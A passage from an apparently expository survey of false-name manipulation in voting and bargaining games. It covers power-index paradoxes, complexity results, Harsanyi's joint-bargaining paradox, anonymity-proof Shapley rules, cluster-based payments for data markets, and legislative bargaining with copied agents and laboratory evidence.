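| The other three-vote member | [9; 6, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The two-vote member | [9; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] | 7/17 ≈ 0.41 | 0.45 |

The annexer has a higher Banzhaf index after the smaller annexation than after the larger one. Aziz and colleagues call this the annexation non-monotonicity paradox. The larger annexation lets the annexer decide 8 coalitions instead of 7, but it also lets each one-vote member decide two instead of one, so the annexer's share is smaller. They prove that this can't happen with the Shapley-Shubik index, which they prefer partly because annexation never lowers the annexer's index.

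### How hard it is to find a profitable split

Most of the splits in the table don't help the member who makes them, so a manipulator has to search for one that does. Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether any profitable split exists is *NP-hard* for the Shapley-Shubik index. An efficient method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known.

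One of these problems asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, multiplying each by 8 gives three large members with 24, 16 and 8 votes. The council also has a member with one vote and another with two, and its quota is 27. The two-vote member can be pivotal only if some of the large members together have exactly 24 votes, half of the large members' total. They do, because 3 = 2 + 1, and the two-vote member raises its index from 1/12 to 1/10 by splitting into two members with one vote each. The numbers 5, 2 and 1 can't be divided equally. The same method gives large members with 40, 16 and 8 votes and a quota of 35, and the two-vote member is a dummy, as are the two members it could split into. Anyone who could always recognise a profitable split could therefore solve the number problem.

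Aziz and colleagues claim the same for the Banzhaf index, but their proof doesn't work as printed. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, it produces a council with votes of 24, 16, 8 and 2 and a quota of 26, in which the two-vote member should gain by splitting. Counting the coalitions gives that member an index of 2/12 before the split and 4/24 after it, so it gains nothing. The claim may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

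Even checking whether a proposed split would increase a member's total power can be hard, because it requires computing power indices, and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional name. Rey and Rothe (2018), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that this problem is among the hardest in the complexity class PP, whose problems ask, roughly, whether at least half of all possibilities meet some condition. Computer scientists believe PP is far larger than NP. The result covers mergers and splits into a fixed number of names, for the Shapley-Shubik index and the probabilistic Banzhaf index. Under the probabilistic Banzhaf index, splits are hard to check only with at least three names, because splitting into two never changes the total. Rey and Rothe leave the question open for the normalised Banzhaf index.

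Choosing which players to add to a council or remove from it is harder still. In *Control by Adding Players*, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) study someone who picks new players from a list to raise, lower or preserve a particular member's power. They place this problem among the hardest in an even larger class, NP^PP. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025) obtained the same result for some forms of removal in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*. They add that NP-hardness alone offers little protection, because modern solvers handle many NP-hard problems well, but they consider the hardest problems in NP^PP beyond the reach of such solvers.

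All these results describe the worst case as councils and vote totals grow without limit. The 4-3-2 council has only seven possible splits into whole votes, few enough to check by hand. In larger councils the search stays manageable as long as individual vote counts are moderate. A member with 200 votes has 100 ways to divide them between two names, and a standard algorithm can compute the index for each by counting coalitions by size and total votes. When exact computation takes too long, random sampling can estimate the index. By the formula Aziz and colleagues use, about 6 million randomly drawn orders give an estimate within 0.001 of the true value with a probability of 99.999%.

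An experiment tested splitting on tens of thousands of random councils with 5 to 24 members, each with about 200 votes. The program tried every two-way split into whole votes. It found at least one that raised the Shapley-Shubik index in over 95.5% of councils, and one that raised the Banzhaf index in over 92.5%. Yet fewer than 40% of all splits were profitable by the Shapley-Shubik index and fewer than 45% by the Banzhaf index. A member who splits at random will therefore probably lose power, although calculating first will nearly always turn up a profitable split. These rates may be too high for ordinary councils, since the experiment drew each quota at random between zero and the total number of votes, and many real bodies use a simple majority. The program also counted any gain above 0.002 as profitable, though a gain that small would hardly matter to most members.

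### Rules that discourage splitting

For a council that can't rely on difficult arithmetic, the probabilistic Banzhaf index seems a promising formula because a merged member's index always equals the sum of the two original members' indices. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), it is the only measure with this property among those that average a member's contributions to coalitions in a fixed way.

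But the property covers only two names at a time. When C splits under a quota of 9, each half has an index of 1/8, so together they match C's original 1/4. If C could divide one of the halves again, the index of the other would fall to 1/16, and the total would change. Paying by this index also leaves part of the prize unspent. The original council would pay out 67.5 of the 90, and the council with C split would pay out 45. Scaling up the payments to use the whole prize would mean paying by the normalised index, and C would again gain from splitting.

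*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same problem in markets that pay people for data used to train AI models. It proves that no rule can pay every registered name exactly its Shapley value and also prevent people from gaining by using several names. Charging for each name reduces the problem. In the 4-3-2 council with a quota of 9 and a prize of 90, a second name brings A an extra 15, a third another 9 and a fourth 6 more, so with a fee of 10 per extra name, A would use only two names.

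Their main proposal is to group names that seem to belong together and compute values for the groups. If the council knows that C controls both single votes, it can treat them as one member again, and the split has no effect. For training data, a computer can often detect near-identical examples submitted under different names. A clean split leaves no such trace, and Burnat and Davidson say that detecting it requires evidence about the owners, such as linked accounts or identity checks. A council faces this same difficulty because one vote looks like any other.

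### Influence is not income

A member can raise its index without gaining anything. Aziz and colleagues cite Felsenthal and Machover's distinction between members who want influence over decisions and members who want a share of a prize. Splitting changes very little for a member that wants only influence. The member with 200 votes loses four fifths of its Banzhaf index by splitting, but its controller can still pass any motion by voting both halves the same way. Similarly, B and the two halves of C still have 5 votes between them. The index changes only because it assumes that the votes under each name are cast independently.

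The index and the payoff match exactly if the council pays members according to their indices. If it computes those indices from a list of registered names, C gets its extra money no matter how it votes.

Without such a formula, the members' bargaining would have to produce the same amounts. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the members could join in random order and give the whole prize to whoever completes a winning coalition. But if C's halves always join together, C's split has no effect, and all three members still average 30. The split moves 15 from B to A only if the halves join separately, and C's controller has no reason to arrange that unless A pays. The procedure for the Banzhaf index is more contrived, because the council would have to list every case in which a member could turn a losing coalition into a winning one, pick one case at random, and pay that member.

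People in Vinacke and Arkoff's board game did not bargain in either of these ways. Player A usually ended up outside the alliance with nothing, although its index was as high as any other player's.

The merger of B and C under a quota of 5 doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Before merging, they can agree to vote together, but A can still tempt one of them away with a better offer. Once they merge, A has no one to tempt away, and the merged member's 5 votes meet the quota alone, so it can take the whole prize whatever index the council uses.

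## A unanimous agreement in which one party appears as several

B and C gained so much by merging because their 5 votes met the quota without A. When a deal needs everyone's consent, no merger can shut anyone out, and two parties who merge can end up with less than they would have received separately. Conversely, a party gains by appearing under several names, provided the deal needs the consent of every one. If the names are interchangeable, the extra ones cost their owner money.

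### Nash's bargaining solution

Economists often analyse unanimous deals with a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party i has a disagreement payoff dᵢ, which is what it gets if the talks fail. An agreement that pays it xᵢ therefore brings it a gain of xᵢ − dᵢ. Nash's solution is the feasible agreement that makes the product of all the gains as large as possible:

(x₁ − d₁) · (x₂ − d₂) · … · (xₙ − dₙ).

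The two firms earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together, so their deal creates a gain of 20. The product of two gains that sum to 20 is largest when they are equal, so each firm gains 10. The first firm gets 20 and the second gets 30, which are also their Shapley values.

Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. The parties leave no gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get the same. The units in which a party measures its utility don't affect the outcome. Ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. Nash worked with two parties, but as Ray and Vohra (2025) note, the solution extends easily to any number. They add that economists have no widely applicable account of deals in which groups of two or more could leave and cooperate on their own. In *pure bargaining* that option doesn't exist, because nobody gains anything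 unless everyone agrees. If n parties are dividing money that they all value alike, and each gets nothing without an agreement, each receives 1/n of it.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Let A, B and C divide 90 on these terms, so that each gets 30. If B and C merge before the talks, two parties remain and each gets 45, which leaves B and C with 15 less between them than before. John Harsanyi, another game theorist, described this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977. In general, two of n equal parties have 2/n of the prize while they bargain separately and 1/(n − 1) once they merge, so they lose

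2/n − 1/(n − 1) = (n − 2) / (n(n − 1)).

Two agents that merge lose nothing when n = 2, because nobody is left to bargain with, but they lose something for every larger n. In a group of ten, the pair loses 44% of what it had.

The usual explanation is that a merger gives up a veto. While B and C are separate, either can stop the deal, so A has to satisfy both. After they merge, A has to satisfy only one party. The two members who merged under a quota of 9 lost voting power for the same reason.

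Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extended Nash's solution to groups by treating a group as one player whose preferences combine its members' preferences. They found that forming a group doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, express this solution as maximising a product in which each member's gain is raised to the power 1/c, where c is the size of its group. With B and C in one group, the product is x_A · √x_B · √x_C, and maximising it gives A 45 and B and C 22.5 each.

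The result follows from assuming that when the members of a group are all alike, each gets what it would get if one of them bargained for all. The group then counts as one bargainer, whatever its size. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other solutions for players in groups also reduce to this one in pure bargaining, so the paradox arises there under all six solutions.

Other economists dropped the assumption. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of zero or more. If α is 0, B and C together get 45 and the paradox remains. If α is 1 they get 60, the same as before, and if α is 2 they get 72. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models the bargaining process itself and reaches a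 similar conclusion. When every player has the same chance to make proposals, whether or not it has joined a coalition, forming one is no longer a disadvantage in the example the paper examines.

These remedies suit people or firms, who were separate before they joined forces, but they are risky when a party can create new members. With α equal to 1, an agent entitled to 45 could start one copy, declare the pair a group, and get 60 to A's 30. Setting α to 0 removes that incentive but restores the penalty on B and C. No value of α handles both cases, because the formula depends only on the number of members, not on where they came from.

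In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the deal by an internal vote. A group's total share rises with the majority it requires for ratification and doesn't depend on the group's size. A clan of ten copies might therefore announce that all ten must approve any deal. Since copies with one shared goal would accept and reject the same offers, the announcement should help only if the other side believes the copies have separate interests.

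### When merging does pay

Chae and Heidhues also found that merging can help outside pure bargaining. Their clearest example, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, is two cable television operators in different towns, each negotiating with a different broadcaster. If the operators merge, they no longer depend on a single deal. They can count on the income from one town while they bargain in the other, and the two owners share the risk that either deal fails.

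A party that fears a breakdown concedes more. In Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 account of bargaining, each side has a maximum risk of breakdown it will accept to hold out for its own offer, and the side with the lower maximum concedes. The process ends at Nash's solution.

Suppose each operator divides 90 with a broadcaster that cares only about expected money, while the operator's utility is the square root of its money. Under Nash's solution, an operator with one market gets 30. If two operators merge, share everything equally and bargain in each town as if the income from the other were settled, they get about 41 per town. They haven't given up a veto by merging, since each broadcaster still faces a single operator, as it did before.

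### One party under several names

In the simplest unanimous deal, A and B need each other to earn 90, and the Shapley value gives each 45. Now let B appear under k names and declare all of them necessary. In any order of arrival, whoever comes last completes the deal and earns the full 90. Each of the k + 1 names is equally likely to be last, so B collects

k/(k + 1)

of the prize. Two names bring B 60, three bring 67.5 and nine bring 81. Nash's solution gives the same figures if it counts every name as a party. B's gain from a second name is 15, which is exactly what B and C lost when they merged, since a rule that sees only names can't distinguish one party with two names from two parties. In a deal among n parties, Burnat and Davidson show, appearing k times multiplies a party's Shapley payment by nk/(n + k − 1).

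A can also use several names. If A uses m names and B uses k, B's share is k/(k + m). With a fee of 10 for each extra name, a second name raises B's net income from 45 to 50 if A has one name, and from 30 to 35 if A has two. The same is true for A, so each does better with two names whatever the other does. Both then end up with 35, whereas they would have had 45 with one name each.

The extra names must be necessary, or at least appear so. Burnat and Davidson mention a data provider that holds both halves of a translation pair, where either half alone is worth little. The controller of an AI agent could do the same by splitting a password between two instances. Two instances that both serve B would accept the same deals, so, as with a council member's split votes, B profits only if a formula pays per name or if A mistakes the instances for independent parties. If each instance seeks money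 for itself, the vetoes become real, but the money may not go to B.

### Why the formula cannot be repaired

The deal above is enough to prove Burnat and Davidson's theorem that no rule paying every name exactly its Shapley value can be *false-name-proof*, meaning that nobody can gain by using several names. When A and B use one name each, the rule must pay them 1/2 each. When B appears as two necessary names, the rule must pay the three names 1/3 each, so B's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The conflict therefore arises even if every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and adding a member never lowers a coalition's value.

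An older result is more general. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005), Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues used essentially the same example to show that no false-name-proof rule can both pay out the whole value and give equal amounts to players in identical positions. The Shapley value does both, so the later theorem follows from theirs. Their result doesn't apply to the probabilistic Banzhaf index because that index leaves part of the prize unpaid.

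With a fixed list of players, the Shapley value resists manipulation rather well. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) considers groups that misreport which members contributed what. In its example, the managers of a company's search and email advertising credit 12 points of their joint success to email alone. The pair's total payment stays the same as long as the reported contribution of the third service, display advertising, doesn't change. If the misreport also changes that contribution, the pair can gain 2 points. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except in games with exactly two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that pays out everything, treats equals equally, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, and never rewards a group for understating its own worth or for reshuffling credit among its members without changing others'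 reported contributions. Their proof assumes a fixed list of players, and B breaks that assumption.

### Copies that can replace each other

Two copies of an agent can usually do the same work, so a deal will often need only one of them. Yokoo and colleagues study a deal that needs a skill called a and either b or c. If three players hold one skill each, the game is the same as the council with a quota of 6, where A could win with either partner and nobody could win without A. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the player with a and 1/6 for each of the others.

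If B owns both b and c, it gets 1/3 by entering them under separate names and 1/2 by entering them under one. It can also get 1/2 by bringing b and hiding c, since a and b are then equally necessary. With k interchangeable names, A's skill is pivotal unless it comes first, so A gets k/(k + 1) and B is left with 1/(k + 1). B's share is exactly what A would get if the deal needed all of B's names. With a prize of 90, B receives:

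| Names B uses | If the deal needs all of them | If the deal needs any one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 |

The core gives interchangeable names less. As in that council, the only division in the core gives A the whole prize, because if b's owner got anything, A could offer c's owner slightly less.

Merging therefore benefits separate owners of interchangeable skills, as it did B and C under a quota of 6. Harsanyi's paradox doesn't arise here because neither owner had a veto to lose, and merging gives them a joint one.

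### Paying skills instead of names

Yokoo and colleagues tried to make names irrelevant by defining the game over skills, which in their usage include resources. The organiser knows every skill that players might have and what each set of skills can earn, but not how many players there are or which skills each one has. Players declare their skills, the organiser calculates a payment for each skill, and each player collects the payments for the skills it declared. A player can use several names, pose with others as a single player, or hide a skill, but it can't claim a skill it lacks, because the others would discover the lie when they asked it to use that skill.

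Since the rule pays the same for a skill under any name, neither splitting into several players nor posing as one changes anyone's income. When the deal needs a, b and c, B gets 2/3 for b and c whether it uses one name or two. The rule stops B from gaining by splitting by paying it the higher amount from the start. A gets 1/3, although A and B are equally indispensable. B's income also depends heavily on how the organiser draws up the list of skills, because B earns more if its work counts as two skills than if it counts as one.

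The method doesn't stop anyone from hiding a skill. If the deal needs skill a and either b or c, and B has both b and c, then B gets 1/3 in total by declaring both skills and 1/2 by declaring only b.

### The anonymity-proof core

To deal with hiding as well, Yokoo and colleagues proposed the *anonymity-proof core*. For every set of skills that players might declare, the organiser chooses in advance a division in the core of that set. It must choose these divisions so that no player ever earns more by declaring fewer skills.

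In the deal with interchangeable skills, this leaves only one possibility. When players declare all three skills, the core gives everything to a. If b earned anything when only a and b were present, B would hide c to collect it, so b must earn nothing in that case either. B then gains nothing by hiding c, but it also gets nothing when its skill is indispensable.

Often no such set of choices exists. It can't exist if the core is empty for some set of skills, and with four or more skills it may not exist even when no core is empty. Yokoo and colleagues therefore also define a *least anonymity-proof core*, which always exists. It allows a group to gain by leaving the deal, but keeps the largest such gain as small as possible. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the organiser must prepare a division for every possible set of skills, and 20 skills give more than a million sets.

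### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a rule that always exists and costs little more to compute than the ordinary Shapley value. The organiser first calculates the Shapley value of each skill as if every skill on the list were present. It then divides whatever the declared skills can earn in proportion to those values. If T is the full list and S the set of declared skills, skill s receives

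v(S) · φₛ(T) / Σ φₜ(T),

where the sum runs over the skills t in S.

In the deal with interchangeable skills, the values of a, b and c are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 when all three are declared. If B declares b and c, it gets 1/3 of the prize of 90, or 30. If it hides c, the prize is split between a and b in the ratio 4 to 1, and B gets 18. Hiding a skill can never increase a player's payoff under this rule, because an extra skill never reduces the total to be divided. It also adds the same amount to the player's own value and to the sum of everyone's, which can't lower the player's fraction.

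The drawback is that payments depend on skills nobody brought. When only a and b are present they are equally necessary, yet b earns a quarter of what a does because c might have been there. Ohta and colleagues show that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. In a game with four skills, for example, suppose a set of skills earns 1 if it includes both a and b or both c and d. When only a, b and d are present, d adds nothing, so a rule that never pays useless skills must give the whole 1 to a and b. A player who holds a, b and c could hide c to reach that situation, so the rule must pay that player the whole 1 for declaring all three. That leaves nothing for d. By the same argument, each of the other skills also gets nothing, which contradicts the requirement that the rule pay out 1 in total.

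The sacrifice may be modest in practice. Ohta and colleagues generated 100 random games for each list size they tested, from 3 to 12 skills. Their rule's divisions differed from those of the ordinary Shapley value by about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

Copying causes trouble for both anonymity-proof rules because they rely on the assumption that players can hide skills but not invent them. Yokoo and colleagues mention a version in which players could declare several copies of one skill, but leave it for later work. An agent that copies itself has a second, working instance, and no test of its abilities would expose a lie. A rule under which hiding a skill never pays is also one under which an extra copy never lowers its owner's income. In the example, B earns 18 with b alone and would earn another 12 by making the copy c, even though the deal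 doesn't require c.

The organiser must also decide how many copies to put on the list, and copying has no natural upper limit. If the list contains a and nine interchangeable versions of b, a single b that turns up with a gets 1/82 of the prize, or about 1.10. If B runs all nine, B gets 9.

### Paying clusters of names

Burnat and Davidson designed the *quotient semivalue*, which pays groups of related names, to avoid paying for copies. A semivalue, such as the Shapley value, is a weighted average of a player's contributions to coalitions, where the weights depend only on a coalition's size and the number of players.

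The organiser compares every pair of submitted items and links those that seem to be the same, using evidence such as near-identical content or a shared source. Each set of linked items forms a cluster. The organiser replaces each cluster with a standard version, so that ten copies of an example don't count ten times when it measures what the data adds to a model. It then calculates each cluster's semivalue and divides the cluster's payment among the names that contributed to it.

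Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulator gains nothing if its tricks leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and its names together keep the same share of each cluster. The last condition is easy to violate. If two owners share a cluster and the organiser pays each name equally, an owner who registers three names instead of one raises its share from 1/2 to 3/4, so an owner can again gain by adding names within the cluster.

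The table compares the rules for a prize of 90 when B owns b and c. The last row assumes that the organiser has correctly grouped everything B owns.

| Rule | All three skills needed: one name | Two names | a and either b or c needed: one name | Two names | c hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of names | 45 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Shapley value of skills | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
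| Anonymity-proof core | depends on the division chosen | the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Shapley value of clusters | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Only the clusters give B 45 throughout, and only because the organiser has information that the other rules do not use. Burnat and Davidson measured how much this information matters in a simulated market with eight data providers. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider that split its data among three names received 1.60 times its honest payment, and one that also submitted duplicates received 1.74 times. Using evidence from the content or source of the data cut the second figure to 0.96, slightly below the honest payment, but splitting without duplicates still brought in 1.61 times the honest payment. That gain disappeared only when the program was given the true owners.

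Even the gain of 1.60 is well below the 2.4 that the formula for unanimous deals gives for eight parties and three names. Presumably each provider's data could partly replace the others', which weakens the effect of splitting.

Accepting weaker evidence of a link can increase the gain from splitting. When Burnat and Davidson lowered the similarity needed for a link to 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1, the clean splitter's gain rose to 1.84 because the program had begun to group independent providers. In a test where 40% of the links between unrelated items were false and names in a cluster shared equally, the gain from splitting and submitting near-duplicates reached 2.46. The threshold needed to stop the manipulation also varied with the material. It was 0.90 or higher for images and 0.90 or lower for news text, where the altered copies escaped detection at 0.95.

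False links would be especially likely with AI agents, since thousands of unrelated customers may run the same model and their agents may write and act alike. If a shared model counted as evidence of a shared owner, the organiser could group B and C even though they are independent parties to a unanimous deal. Their combined payment would fall from 60 to 45, the same loss as in Harsanyi's paradox, though neither had agreed to merge.

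## A majority bargain in which the next proposer is drawn at random

A second name was valuable in a unanimous deal because nobody could leave it out. Under majority rule the other members can, so its value depends on how often they want its vote and how often it gets to make the offer. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) provides the standard model of this kind of bargaining. A member drawn at random proposes a division of a fixed prize, and the members vote on the proposal without amending it. If it fails, a new draw picks the next proposer, and this repeats until a proposal passes.

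The usual solution is a *stationary equilibrium*, in which each member's behaviour depends only on the current offer, not on who refused what in earlier rounds, and no member could do better by behaving differently. If behaviour can also depend on earlier rounds, the model has many other equilibria.

Take three members with one vote each, where two votes win and everyone is equally likely to propose. There is no discounting, meaning that the prize is worth as much in a later round as now. Before the draw, each member expects 1/3. A failed proposal returns everyone to the same position, so a member accepts any offer of at least 1/3. The proposer needs only one partner. It therefore offers 1/3 to one of the others, nothing to the third, and keeps 2/3. A member proposes a third of the time and receives an invitation another third of the time, which confirms the starting figure:

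1/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/3.

The partner settles for half of what the proposer gets because a refusal could leave it outside the next coalition, with nothing.

### A group of four in which one member adds a copy

With four members and a quota of 3, each expects 1/4. The proposer buys two partners for 1/4 each and keeps 1/2.

Suppose one member starts a copy, and the group gives the copy a vote. There are now five votes, and 3 is still a majority. The two instances act as a clan, so the game is [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. Let x be the share the clan expects and y the share each of the three single members expects, so that x + 3y = 1. Let p be the clan's chance of proposing.

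When the clan proposes, it needs one partner and keeps 1 − y. A single member needs two more votes, which it can get from the clan for x or from the other two single members for 2y. It will choose whichever requires giving away less.

If the clan were cheaper, everyone would invite it, and it would be in every winning coalition. Its expected share would then satisfy

x = p(1 − y) + (1 − p)x,

which simplifies to x = 1 − y. Together with x + 3y = 1, this gives the clan the whole prize and the others nothing, so the clan could not have been the cheaper choice.

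If the clan were more expensive, nobody would invite it, and it would earn something only by proposing. Then x = p(1 − y), which works out at

x = 2p/(3 − p).

This is more than 2/5 only if p is more than 1/2. Below that, the clan would not in fact demand more than two single members together. So as long as the clan proposes at most half the time, it must demand exactly as much as the two together, which means x = 2y. The clan then expects 2/5 and each single member 1/5.

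The calculation doesn't depend on how the group draws its proposers. It could draw *by head*, giving each of the five instances the same chance, or *by controller*, giving the clan one chance in four like everyone else. What changes is how often the single members invite the clan. If they do so with probability r, then

x = p(1 − y) + (1 − p)rx, so r = (1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, uses the same voting game as an example and arrives at the same rate.

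| Draw | Clan proposes | Single proposers invite the clan | Clan's income from proposing | Clan's income from invitations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By head | 2/5 of the time | 1/3 of the time | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| By controller | 1/4 of the time | 2/3 of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An extra chance to propose makes the clan more willing to refuse an offer and wait. A proposer would then have to offer the clan more than two single members combined, so single members choose each other as partners more often, until the share the clan will accept is back at 2/5.

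### The copy's vote and the copy's turn

To separate the value of the copy's vote from the value of its turn to propose, suppose the copy can propose but not vote. The group still has four equal votes and a quota of 3, but the clan now proposes 2/5 of the time. By the same reasoning, the clan still expects 1/4 of the prize, because the others invite it into a third of their proposals instead of two thirds. In this group, the copy's vote is worth 3/20 of the prize and its turn to propose is worth nothing.

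That stops being true when the clan proposes more than half the time. Suppose the group caps the clan at two votes but lets every instance it runs enter the draw. With three instances, the clan makes half of the proposals and still expects 2/5. With four it expects 8/17, or about 0.47, with nine it expects 2/3, and with a hundred about 0.96. The single members no longer invite it, but they propose less often as the clan adds instances. If a group limits votes but not entries in the draw, the clan can still gain by adding instances, though here only once it has more than all its rivals together.

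Adding votes can change the result much faster. If the clan adds a third instance with a vote, there are six votes and the quota rises to 4. The three single members can no longer win without the clan, so it has a veto and everyone has to invite it. The equation x = 1 − y now applies, and the clan expects the whole prize under either method of drawing proposers.

Acting as a clan also matters at this point. Five unrelated members would expect 1/5 each, so two copies that bargained separately would collect 2/5, the same as a clan of two. Six unrelated members would expect 1/6 each, so three copies that bargained separately would collect only 1/2, less than a clan of three.

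### When everyone has to agree

Under unanimity, the draw pays for copies directly. Suppose a payment next round is worth only δ times the same payment now, with δ below 1. The proposer must give every other party δ times its expected share. A party that proposes with probability p and expects v therefore has

v = p[1 − δ(1 − v)] + (1 − p)δv,

and the terms cancel to leave v = p. The clan in the example expects 2/5 if the group draws by head and 1/4 if it draws by controller. With nine instances and three rivals it would expect 3/4 by head. Its votes are irrelevant, since the others need its consent anyway. In a deal between only two parties, a clan of k instances facing a single rival would get k/(k + 1), which is what B collected in the previous section by declaring k names necessary, though here the clan has only one veto.

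Discounting is needed to get an answer because the equation reduces to v = v when δ = 1. Unanimity differs from majority rule because a proposer who needs everyone's agreement cannot replace a party that demands a large share with two that would accept less. Discounting does not cause this difference, since the clan in the five-vote group still expects 2/5 under both draws as long as δ is at least 0.6.

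### Why the Shapley-Shubik index is higher

The clan of two has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/2. A had the same index in the council after C split its two votes, because the same combinations of players win in both games. The bargaining model gives the clan only 2/5, but once the clan has a veto, the model gives it more than the index does.

| Voting instances in the clan | Game | Expected share in the bargaining model | Shapley-Shubik index |
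|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | [4; 3, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | 3/4 |

Montero explains the gap with the *nucleolus*, a way of dividing the prize that David Schmeidler proposed in 1969. A winning coalition's excess under a given division is the prize minus what its members receive, which is what they could gain by leaving together. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the game with a clan of two, it gives the clan 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. The clan with one partner then has an excess of 2/5, as do the three single members together.

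She reads these shares as prices. A proposer pays its partners their prices and keeps the rest, so it looks for a coalition with the largest excess. At the Shapley-Shubik figures of 1/2 and 1/6, the clan would cost a single member 1/2, while two other single members would cost only 1/3. Nobody would invite the clan, and the single members would be in enough demand to charge more. For the clan to average 1/2 at those prices, it would have to propose exactly 3/5 of the time, but the nucleolus prices hold for any chance of the clan proposing up to 1/2.

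The index counts many coalitions that no proposer would choose, whereas the nucleolus depends on the coalitions that are most attractive given what each member must be offered to agree. Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, also proves that the nucleolus is "self-confirming", meaning that when each player's chance of proposing equals its nucleolus share, the nucleolus is an equilibrium outcome of the bargaining. The Shapley value lacks this property, since if the clan proposes half the time, in line with its index, it still expects 2/5.

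### What people do in the laboratory

This equilibrium is hard for the single members to play, because they must mix invitations to the clan and to each other in exactly the right proportion even though they are indifferent between the two. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) tested whether people adjust their invitations when the draw changes.

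Groups of three subjects at Ohio State University divided $30. Each subject controlled a block of votes out of a total of 99. All three entered a proposal, the computer picked one, and the group voted on it. If it failed, they began again. Newcomers played ten rounds of bargaining for money, with new partners each time, and the experimenters paid out one at random. Further sessions used experienced players. There were three main versions:

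- equal blocks of 33, with equal chances of proposing;
- blocks of 45, 45 and 9, with equal chances;
- blocks of 45, 45 and 9, with chances in proportion to votes.

In every version, any two blocks could win and no block proposed more than half the time. The model therefore predicts the same shares in all three, with 2/3 going to the proposer. (Frechette and colleagues state this for any draw that gives every player some chance of proposing. That cannot be right, because a player who proposed 90% of the time and kept 2/3 would average at least 60%.) In the third version, though, the model predicts that a large block will invite the small one 90% of the time and the other large block only 10%.

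Proposers' choices of partner shifted in the predicted direction. Under the proportional draw, experienced players with large blocks included the small block in 77% of their proposals and the other large block in 47%, which add up to more than 100% because some proposals included both. When every block had an equal chance of proposing, newcomers with large blocks showed no significant preference for either partner. A sign test did not reject the predicted 90%, but the samples were small and a stricter test did reject it.

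When experienced players had equal chances of proposing, the number of votes they held made almost no difference to how much they asked for. Those with 45 votes asked for 53% of the money, and those with 9 votes asked for 52%. Gamson's proportional shares would give a player with 45 votes five sixths of the money in a coalition with a player who has 9.

The model predicted the proposer's advantage less accurately. In accepted proposals, the proposer kept between 49% and 55% on average, compared with the predicted 67%. Subjects turned down nearly all offers below a third, and newcomers also refused about a quarter of the offers between $10 and $14.49. Given those refusals, Frechette and colleagues calculate that a proposer did best by asking for 50% to 55%, so the proposers anticipated their partners' responses well. When the prize halved after each failed round, the model predicted that the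 proposer's share would rise to 5/6, or about 83%, but experienced proposers got 59%.

Their simulations also show that records of agreements can mislead anyone trying to measure the value of copies. Even when every simulated player followed the model exactly, a standard regression showed shares rising with votes, because larger blocks proposed more often and so took the proposer's larger share. Records from the five-vote group would be misleading in a similar way. When the clan is in the winning coalition, it averages 2/3 of the prize under a draw by head and 8/15 under a draw by controller. Someone who looked only at winning coalitions would wrongly conclude that drawing by head favours the clan, because they would miss that the clan is left out more often under that draw.

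None of these subjects saw the number of voters change. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, compared groups of three with groups that had a fourth member, using 160 subjects at the University of Nottingham. Each group divided 120 points, and its members always had equal chances of proposing. The table gives average earnings over all ten periods, with the model's prediction in brackets.

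| Game | Member with 3 votes | Each member with 2 votes | New member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 70 (118) | 25 (1) | – |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 41 (40) | 39 (40) | – |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 53 (45) | 30 (30) | 8 (15) |

The strongest member earned more in the enlarged group than in the second game, even though it never needed the newcomer's vote. In the second game, its rivals could pair with each other as easily as with the strongest member. Doing so in the enlarged group would also have meant giving the newcomer a share, so they invited the strongest member more often.

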